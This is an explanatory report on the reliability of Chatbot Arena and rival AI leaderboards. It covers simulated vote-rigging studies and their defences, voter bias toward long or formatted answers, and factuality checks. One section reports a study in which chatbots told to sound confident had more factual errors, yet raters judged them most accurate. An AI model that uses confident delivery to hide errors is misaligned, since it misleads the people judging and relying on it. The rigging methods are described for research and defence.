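Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. However, it compared only six models, so its top two were less likely to be closely matched than the top two in a long list. Its ranking was also fairly robust when a language model was the judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the experts. Basketball results, which involve no opinion, were almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena votes. Deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

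A lead of several points is much harder to undo. By the arithmetic above, erasing Argon's 18-point lead over Opus 5.5 in October would take roughly 200 to 300 well-chosen deletions, or 2% to 3% of the votes the two models had received.

Arena deletes some votes when it cleans its data. In July 2025 it reported that de-duplication removed about 10% of all votes, and that it classed a further group of less than 4% as attempts to make a model reveal its name. The choice of cleaning rules could decide which of two nearly tied models ranks higher, but it seems to have little effect on the rankings as a whole. After Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, it found minimal changes in the rankings, though scores based on few votes could move more.

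### Simulated rigging

A company or its fans could also cast dishonest votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a copy of the public data, with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one example, rigging moved a small Microsoft model up 15 places, whereas about 27,000 honest new votes moved it up only one. Rigging only the target model's own battles was far less efficient and could take more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place.

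In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 false votes and raised some models by as many as 20 places. Twenty-three models gained more than ten places, and eight reached the top five. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

They also simulated two forms of manipulation that need no false votes. In the first, people vote sincerely but enter only the kinds of prompt on which the favored model does well. This raised some models by up to 15 places. In the second, someone adds up to ten copies of a model that usually loses to the favored model but often beats the favored model's rivals. This exploits a known weakness of the Borda count and also raised models by up to 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. Combining the two raised one model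 by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten.

A gain of 15 places often reflects only a small change in score. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores were the easiest to move, because a small increase carries them past many rivals. In October 2026, Arena's top 30 models were all within 49 points of each other, so a gain of 20 places among them could mean a change of only a few percentage points in expected win rate.

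Fleisig and colleagues found that larger arenas are harder to rig, because the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. If 2,000 false votes are enough for a small gain among 100,000 votes, the same gain would take about 180,000 among the 9.2 million in Arena's November text table. New models are easier to rig because their scores depend on only a few thousand votes. For a model with 5,000 votes, 100 false wins over similar opponents would add about 7 points, as much as the gap between first and second place in November. However, a dishonest voter would rarely see any one model.

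All these results come from simulations. Fleisig and colleagues deliberately avoided changing the live rankings, as did Min and colleagues, who worked offline. Both studies mostly assume that the attacker can recognise the anonymous models and that no defence removes the false votes. The simulations show how sensitive the scores are to false votes, but they are not evidence that anyone has rigged the live leaderboard.

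### Defences and incentives

LMSYS's 2024 test for anomalous users compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. It runs at five random points in a user's first 100 votes so that nobody can plan around it. The suspicious users in LMSYS's small trial had entered meaningless prompts, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the test would catch someone trying to look normal. Arena has not published how many deliberate rigging attempts its current filter stops.

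Arena's other defences include bot detection and a language model that looks for prompts meant to expose a model's identity. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring verified accounts and limiting how many battles a person can view without voting. They warn that rigging would remain hard to detect if a group shared the work, or if each person voted honestly most of the time.

Selective prompts need a different defence, because the votes are sincere. Arena could group similar prompts and limit the weight of each group. To counter added copies of a model, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. Preventing anyone from submitting many similar models at once would be simpler.

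Bettors, like developers, have a reason to interfere, because some betting markets pay out according to Arena's scores. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a contract that depended on which company had the highest score at noon, US Eastern time, on 31 December 2025. It had 531 traders and a trading volume of $447,000. The contract did not account for margins of error, so a one-point lead would have settled the bet even if it was statistically meaningless. Ties for first place went to the company that came first in the alphabet. Another market, listed in Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*, let people bet on whether a new Claude model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1530 points.

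Trading volume doesn't measure how much a cheat could profit, and none of this shows that a trader has interfered with Arena. Interference has been suspected in at least one case elsewhere. According to *What to do when prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto, someone allegedly edited an online map of Ukraine to affect a bet on who controlled a piece of territory.

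### How many forged votes a lead can survive

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many false votes a lead can withstand under any attack strategy, rather than simulating particular attacks. The calculation uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on model A in every battle between A and B. For a bet of size λ (lambda), a win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ/2, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

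If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that A is better, and any money beyond that is spare evidence. A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1 + λ/2. If K is the gambler's money, the number of forged votes that the lead can withstand is

ln(0.05 × K) / ln(1 + λ/2)

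rounded down.

Suppose A wins 1,200 of 2,000 battles, with no ties, and λ is 0.2. The gambler ends up with 1.1^1200 × 0.9^800, or about 12 trillion units, and the lead can withstand 284 forged votes. It would take 400 forged wins to produce the whole lead, but the certificate covers only 284 because luck could account for some of it. Changing a genuine loss into a win shifts the result more than adding a win, so the lead can withstand only 134 changed votes. If A were chosen as the best of 27 private variants, the lead could withstand about 35 fewer forged votes.

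Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes, because the best size depends on how large the lead is. The guarantee holds even if attackers can always see the certificate and cast all their false votes in one burst. If the win rate changes over time, the basic certificate shows only that A had an advantage at some point. A second version covers A's average lead so far and gives slightly lower numbers.

They tested ordinary confidence intervals and their own method on resampled Arena votes, using three pairs of models in which the attacker promoted the slightly worse one. The ordinary intervals wrongly showed the worse model to be better in 40% of trials after 100 forged votes and in every trial after 400. With the new method, this happened in about 1% of trials in both cases. Even without any forged votes, the ordinary intervals were wrong 7% of the time, because they were checked repeatedly as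 votes arrived and each check was another chance for a false result.

Khosravi and Huo then applied the method to 1.8 million real Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For clearly separated pairs of models, the order could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many changed ones. The closest of the four pairs they plotted could withstand about 200. These figures apply to direct battles between two models. A leaderboard score also depends on battles with every other opponent, so the figures don't directly give the number of votes needed to change a published rank.

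When Khosravi and Huo required all the pairwise claims to hold at once, they could not certify that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that stricter standard, the votes didn't establish which model ranked higher, even if every vote was genuine.

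## Do voters reward correct answers or pleasing ones?

An honest voter can still pick the wrong answer. To find out how often this happens, LMSYS had graduate students at Berkeley serve as experts and review 160 past battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

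The experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no single right answer.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading the answers would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. The same calculation, which ignores ties, gives the "without reading" rows below.

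| | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama-2-13B: actual agreement | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Against Llama-2-13B: without reading | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo: actual agreement | 74% | 83% | 79% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo: without reading | 67% | 71% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, GPT-4 Turbo usually won, and once that is known, a single vote hardly helped predict which answer the experts would choose. Votes in the GPT-3.5 battles were more informative. Because there were so few battles, each rate is uncertain by at least six percentage points.

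As a group, though, the voters picked the right winner against both opponents and only understated its lead. Their win rate against Llama-2-13B corresponds to about 250 points on Arena's scale, and the experts' win rates to 330 and 370. Random mistakes have this effect because they push every win rate towards 50% without changing the order of the models. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are more serious because they can put the wrong model first.

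Agreement with experts can't rule out that second kind of mistake. The students may have liked long, well-organised answers for the same reasons as everyone else, and using a search engine would not have corrected this preference.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found less agreement in *Search Arena*, a later study of a branch of Arena for chatbots that search the web. Three experts reviewed 100 votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% that random guessing would give. The researchers expected some disagreement, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it.

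The harshest audit is by Surge AI, a company that reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Such votes clearly happen, but if voters chose at random, a reviewer would disagree with only half of their decisive votes. The 52% would therefore make Arena's voters worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with either of the other checks. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. It also has a commercial interest, because public benchmarks help it sell data and evaluation products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*.

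Surge AI also claims that voters skim for two seconds and click. *RSI Arena* tested something close to this by counting a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers and the vote passed some other checks. In its first arena 1,291 of 1,685 votes counted, and in its second 1,319 of 1,444 did. So at most 23% of votes in the first and 9% in the second were too hasty, though Arena's own visitors may be less careful.

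### How style control works

Even voters who read both answers may prefer the longer or neater one. Chatbots use Markdown to format their answers with headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to separate the effect of length and formatting from the rest of a model's appeal.

The method first measures each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts its headings, lists and bold passages. For each of these four features, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total, (A − B) / (A + B). A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The method then rescales these differences so that 1 equals one standard deviation.

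The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula, each with a weight γ (gamma):

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Arena estimates the strengths and the weights together from the votes. These can be separated because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some battles and shorter ones in others. If models win more often when their answer is the longer one, the fit gives length a positive weight. Arena then ranks the models by their strengths, θ, alone to estimate how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

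In 2024, LMSYS estimated these weights:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% better odds of winning. If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 56% of the time, the same rate as a 43-point lead would give its model. Formatting has little effect once the formula includes length, mainly because long answers tend to contain more headings and lists.

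The adjustment changed the rankings of several well-known models. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which had shared sixth place, fell to eleventh and eighteenth respectively, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. First place did not change, but on difficult prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

Style control is now part of Arena's main text ranking. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively. The data company Scale AI also uses style control in its rival arena, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

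Arena doesn't apply style control by default on every leaderboard. In August 2025 it made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In the Search Arena data, length had a weight of 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 when people wanted a simple fact. A single weight for every prompt would therefore correct too much for questions like "when did the bridge open?" and too little for requests like a market analysis.

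### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

A longer answer may win because it is better. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. If length helped in 2024 only because longer answers were more complete, the fit would still have given length a weight of 0.249, and a model whose answers were typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would have wrongly lost about 43 points.

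The four features also miss much of what makes an answer pleasing. A model's score still includes any votes it gains by stating false things in a calm, expert tone. Adjusting for emotional tone helps only partly, and it has the same weakness as adjusting for length, because a positive tone may go along with real quality, as Arena acknowledges. Flattery is even harder to measure, and it matters more for safety.

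To separate the two explanations, Arena could show some voters an answer with headings and others the same text without them. Any difference in votes would then be due to the headings. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested how much the choice of features matters. They used about 137,000 decisive votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena, and measured each answer as it stood when the person voted. When the formula included only formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. After they added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, the figure for bold fell to 11%, and varied vocabulary had a larger effect, at 17%.

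Varied vocabulary may be only a matter of style, or it may mean that an answer covers more ground. The ranking depends on which features are treated as style. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for the full set of features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more.

Together, these features did little to explain individual votes. The statistical model with formatting alone correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles used to fit it, and the full model did so in 64.2%. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers could then have more confidence in a model that ranks high on both, and would know that a high rank on only one depends partly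 on a judgement about what counts as style.

### Errors that voters miss

Style control estimates what voters reward but doesn't measure whether answers are true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared people's ratings with errors in the answers. One group of paid raters scored the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by chatbots, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group marked specific faults in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, much more than factual errors did.

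Hosking and colleagues then secretly instructed the chatbots to sound either confident and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. They asked raters to mark factual errors in the new answers and checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
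| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters thought the confident answers were the most accurate, but the closer check found the most errors in them. That check covered only about 60 answers for each kind of instruction, so the true order of its three figures is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

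The raters missed these errors even though they had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Arena's voters get no such instructions, but they ask their own questions and may know more about the subject than a paid rater judging answers to a stranger's question. The chatbots of 2023 also made different mistakes from current ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to confidence than of how often they choose a false answer today.

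Many errors are hard to notice without checking the facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 chatbot conversations. Most were not about facts, but 12 answers contained factual claims, and nine of those answers had at least one error. Mistakes were typically plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until they caught it making something up.

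Answers with more citations won more often on Search Arena, and voters seem to have responded more to the number of citations than to their content. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. In a Bradley–Terry fit, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported their claims, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

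These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other advantages. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. But if voters had usually opened the links, the two weights would probably differ much more.

In a more encouraging test, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, hiding the citations so they could not sway voters. In 544 battles between the two versions, voters chose the one with search 143 times and the one without it 156 times, and called the rest ties. On factual questions, however, they favoured the version with search by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.012). Voters can therefore reward better information without seeing its sources. They may also have been rewarding precision, since the answers based on search usually gave more exact figures, dates and names, which make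 a good impression even if nobody checks them.

### Arena's factuality ranking

By July 2026, Arena had begun to check facts itself and offer a ranking that combines the results with the votes. Arena draws a random sample of battles and splits each answer into claims. It keeps only objective claims that someone could verify on the web, such as "The current US president is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job." Automated search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims whose truth it has already established.

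The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a larger gap makes the win count for more. If p_A and p_B are the two averages, the result is

1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

where 1 is a complete win for A and ½ is a tie. Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. This stretches small differences in accuracy, so a big lead in factuality points need not mean a big difference in the share of true claims.

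When only one of two answers makes checkable claims, that answer ties if its claims are true on the whole and loses if they are false. An answer that makes no claims can't lose, so ranking on factuality alone would reward a model for saying nothing useful. Arena therefore combines votes and factuality results in one Bradley–Terry fit, weighting votes at 75% and factuality at 25%. It considers 25% enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. The combined ranking is off by default, and visitors have to select it under "Corrections". Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) warns that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

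Arena has checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. About 87% were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors were spread independently, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the actual share would be lower.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factuality scores, and calls the two "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated. As factuality gets more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or keep their scores, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or keep theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Vote scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more accurate. The most factual Gemini models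 are still those of the 2.5 series, from 2025. So a newer model's higher rank is poor evidence that it makes fewer false statements.

The index tests truth more directly than style control does, but it doesn't weight errors by how much they matter, so a wrong dose of medicine counts the same as a wrong release date for a film. It also averages over claims, so an answer with 20 claims and one with five score the same at 87% accuracy, although the longer one would typically contain two or three errors and the shorter one fewer than one. The search agents make mistakes too, and may accept a false statistic that many websites repeat. The fact-check of 50 conversations found errors of this kind that even reputable sources had printed.

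### What a voter can judge at a glance

Some faults are easier to see than others. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed closely on whether a chatbot had refused a request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether a text contained a factual error (0.64). When one of two answers was irrelevant because it belonged to a different prompt, they gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time.

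Votes should be most reliable when voters can compare an answer with something they already know. Someone who asks for a politer version of her own email knows what she meant to say, and a Spanish speaker who asks for a limerick in Spanish can hear whether it rhymes. For jokes and cat names, quality depends mostly on the voter's reaction.

Voters can only partly check programming answers, because running the code shows whether it works but may not reveal a security flaw or a failure on unusual input. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

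Votes are weakest as evidence of correctness when voters don't know the answer to their own question or haven't read the document they want summarized. Votes from specialists asking about their own field are better evidence. In Arena's checks, models were least accurate on legal and government questions, where few voters are likely to notice a mistake. In February 2026, Arena (2026) was testing a button that checks an answer's claims, which could help if users press it before voting.

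Travel plans, product advice and essays also contain factual claims, so leaving out factual questions would not solve the problem. Simple look-ups made up only 19% of the prompts on Search Arena, but at least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles that Arena audited.

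## Do the rankings agree with other measures of quality?

Researchers can also check a whole ranking against other evidence, such as exams with an answer key, arenas with different voters, or records of what people did with a model's work. They usually measure agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it equals

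1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Two rankings can correlate highly and still disagree about the best models. Suppose two rankings of 20 models match from sixth place down but put the top five in opposite orders. The squared differences in rank add up to 40, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 40)/(20 × 399), or 0.97. Yet someone who chose the first-place model in one ranking would be choosing the fifth-place model in the other.

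Early comparisons covered a very wide range of models, which made agreement easy. *EQ-Bench* (2023) lists Arena scores beside scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For the 14 models with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.97. They ranged from Dolly, with 810 Arena points and 26% on the exam, about what guessing among four options would give, to GPT-4, with 1181 points and 86%. Voters don't need expertise to tell those two models apart. In October 2026, only 49 Arena points separated the top 30 models.

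*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found the same problem with MT-bench, the set of 80 written questions. MT-bench's rank correlation with Arena was 0.90, but its agreement on a stricter measure was only 23%. That measure gives credit for a pair of models only if both rankings separate them with confidence and in the same order.

### Exams and automatic judges

Two later studies found weaker agreement between Arena and exams. *Project MPG* (2024) compared Arena with MMLU, and *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared Arena with MMLU, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and OpenLLM, which combines several tests.

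| Test | Source | Models | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | *EQ-Bench* | 14 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | *Project MPG* | About 12 | 0.85 |
| MMLU | *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.56 |
| GPQA | *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.37 |
| OpenLLM | *Auto-Arena* | 9 | −0.15 |

Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 0.56 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the three MMLU results may not conflict much.

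Even a strong correlation with exam scores would not show that voters recognise correct answers. Larger models tend to know more and write better, so voters who judged only the writing could still rank models much as an exam would. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between Arena scores and multiple-choice medical exam results, and a much stronger one among larger models. The paper suggests that larger models write more coherently and that voters prefer polished answers, which would allow Arena scores to track medical knowledge even if no voter checked the facts.

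Some automatic benchmarks can't serve as independent evidence because they measure their success by agreement with Arena. In *Auto-Arena*, language models question each other and a committee of models picks the winner. The paper treats Arena's scores as a trustworthy sign of general ability and presents the benchmark's 0.92 correlation with them as a strength. If Arena's voters favour long answers, an automatic judge with the same bias will match them better than one without it. *WildBench* (2024) also aims to match Arena, but it reports agreement separately for the top six of its 14 models, because new models will mostly compete with the best. Agreement remained strong among those six.

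*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found less agreement in a newer set of models. It ranked them by having a language model judge each one's answers against those of a single reference model. The average correlation with Arena's text ranking was 0.48 on Kendall's scale, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. This means the judge and the voters agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The disagreement could come from the judge's errors as easily as from the voters'.

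For models that search the web, *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between its automated ranking and Arena's search leaderboard. Two rankings of six models have that correlation if they differ only in the order of two neighbours, and the only swap the paper describes is between fifth and sixth place. Rankings based on two sets of fixed research tasks correlated negatively with the same leaderboard. If those comparisons also covered only a handful of models, the negative correlations could be due to chance.

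### A mathematics champion outside the top ten

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of the same name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Arena added the model to its text leaderboard on 11 September 2026, but no OpenAI model was in the top ten in mid-October or in the top 15 on 22 November. The highest OpenAI model that IT之家 named in its text rankings for 5 to 11 October was the older GPT-5.5, in 29th place with 1477 points.

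Astra ranks first on one other general measure of quality but not on a second. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Astra led that index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on another combined index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable 5.1.

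Ordinary prompts may also be too easy to reveal Astra's advantage. On SEAL Showdown, a rival arena run by Scale AI, only 4% of prompts were reasoning tasks. Suppose two models do equally well on the other 96%, but one wins 90% of comparisons on the reasoning tasks. It would win 51.6% overall, a lead of about 11 rating points. If it won only 48% of comparisons on the other prompts, perhaps because its answers were a little drier, it would rank below the other model.

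A model can therefore have a low text rank and be exceptionally good at mathematics. The text ranking may still be more relevant to someone who mostly wants help with emails, but a physicist choosing a model for long derivations would learn more from FrontierMath.

### One platform, different leaders

Arena's own leaderboards also disagree. On the web development board, each model builds a working page or app, and visitors vote on the result. IT之家 published these rankings for 12 to 18 October 2026:

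| Model | Text | Text, coding prompts only | Web development | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1st | 1st | 9th | 7th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2nd | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6th | Not in top ten | 5th | 3rd |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not in top ten | 9th | 2nd | 2nd |

On the web development board, Opus 5.5 had 1813 ±15 points, Astra 1786 ±11 and Argon 1678 ±15. The 135-point gap between Opus and Argon means Opus should win about 68% of their comparisons. On the text board, where Argon led by 18 points, Opus should win about 47%. Some of the difference may come from Opus running at maximum effort on the web development board and at a lower setting on the text board.

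The two boards probably differ because they give voters different things to judge. A chat voter often reads code or advice, while a web development voter can try the working app. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill being tested as whatever is needed to make an appealing app that works as the user intended. The subject of the prompts doesn't explain the difference, because Argon also led among coding prompts on the text board. In November, two Google models still had the highest scores in Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts, based on 3.1 million votes.

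Voters also separated the leading models more clearly in web development than on text. The first and tenth models were 139 points apart in web development, compared with 31 on text, so the first should beat the tenth 69% of the time in web development and only 54% on text.

### Showdown: the same models, other voters

Scale AI launched Showdown in September 2025. Its voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). While they chat with one model, the site sometimes invites them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. Scale AI verifies users and allows each person one account. People who have made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95% of the total, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking.

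The first Showdown table ranked GPT-5 Chat first, 53 points ahead of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Arena's November 2026 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th and GPT-5 Chat was 126th. Across all 13 models in the first Showdown table, the rank correlation between the two tables is about 0.45.

A larger table that Scale AI published in early 2026 has 20 models in common with Arena's November table. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.8 across these models, but it falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 among the top seven, depending on how one treats ties. The two crowds therefore seem to agree fairly well on which models are strong or weak, but much less clearly on which are best. The estimate for the top seven is rough because it uses so few models. The tables also date from different months, so changes in voters and methods may account for some of the disagreement.

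Showdown and Arena differ most visibly over extended thinking, a setting in which a model works through a problem before answering. The first Showdown table included three Claude models both with and without it, and all three scored higher without it, whereas Arena ranks all three higher with it. This is partly because the two rankings adjust scores differently. Showdown voters tended to favour answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, and Scale AI removes that advantage from the scores. Before any adjustment, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place on Showdown.

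Loading time doesn't explain the results for GPT-5. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analysis of November 2025, GPT-5 Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, tied for first place. The reasoning model GPT-5 at high effort tied for last, with or without the adjustments. With them, GPT-5 ranked lower at each step up in effort, from low to medium to high. Arena, by contrast, ranks the high-effort version 13 places above GPT-5 Chat.

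Scale AI then asked annotators to write prompts for testing GPT-5 against 12 other models. In 846 battles, GPT-5 won a majority against only one model, and it won 26% of its decisive battles against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 faced each model only 55 to 84 times, so the individual win rates are uncertain by about ten percentage points, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5 did much better on capability benchmarks, and Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI designed it for programming and agent tasks rather than chat. Extended thinking helped the Claude models on difficult Showdown prompts, but there were too few of these prompts to affect the ranking. People who mostly ask easy questions gain little from extra reasoning, so their votes are a poor guide to which setting to use for difficult tasks.

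### Programmers choosing code in their own editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers during their daily work. Its add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows two suggested completions, one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, while continuing to type rejects both. Accepting a completion inserts it into the programmer's file and counts as a vote.

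Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The median time to vote was seven seconds. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, followed closely by Codestral, a model built for code.

The ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its overall ranking. The correlations with three fixed coding benchmarks were only −0.15 to 0.10. Chi and colleagues, who include founders of Arena, take this as a sign that human feedback captures something the benchmarks don't measure. But the comparisons cover at most ten models, so even 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance could account for much of the difference between 0.62 and 0.10.

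The tasks differed too. Most Copilot Arena requests were for code to be inserted between existing lines, compared with 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Many chat models were bad at this, mostly because they repeated nearby code or got the formatting wrong. Chi and colleagues found a workaround that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a test of such insertions from 56% to 73%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7% to 49%. A model's rank in an editor therefore depends partly on how well the tool's designers have adapted it, which votes in a chat window can't measure.

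### Images, video and music

People who vote on Arena's image and video leaderboards judge results for their own prompts. A voter who asked for a red bicycle outside a bakery can see at once whether the bicycle is red and whether the shop sign is spelled correctly. In October 2026, Arena also began counting image battles from agent sessions.

The image rankings are far more spread out than the text rankings. In mid-October, OpenAI held the top three places, led by GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst with 1425 points. It should beat the tenth model, which had 1269 points, about 71% of the time, and the thirtieth about 82% of the time. The leading text model should beat the thirtieth only 57% of the time. Voters may find differences between pictures easier to see, or the image models may differ more in quality. On video, the first model led the tenth by 89 points and should beat it about 63% of the time.

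People can judge at a glance whether a poster is attractive, but not whether a diagram of the heart has its valves in the right places or whether a designer could edit the file. Video takes longer to judge because a fault, such as a character's coat changing colour, may appear only halfway through a clip. Music is harder still to compare because a listener has to hear one song after the other, and someone who votes after 20 seconds won't know that a song has no chorus.

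There is little evidence on how these votes compare with ratings by designers, film editors or musicians, so the rankings are best read as measures of appeal to the people who wrote the prompts. That may be enough for someone making a birthday card, but a publisher of anatomy textbooks would need an expert to check the output.

### From votes to outcomes

Few studies link votes to later outcomes. Copilot Arena comes close, because programmers vote by putting code into their own files. But Chi and colleagues recorded only which code the programmers chose, not whether it worked or how much of it remained a week later.

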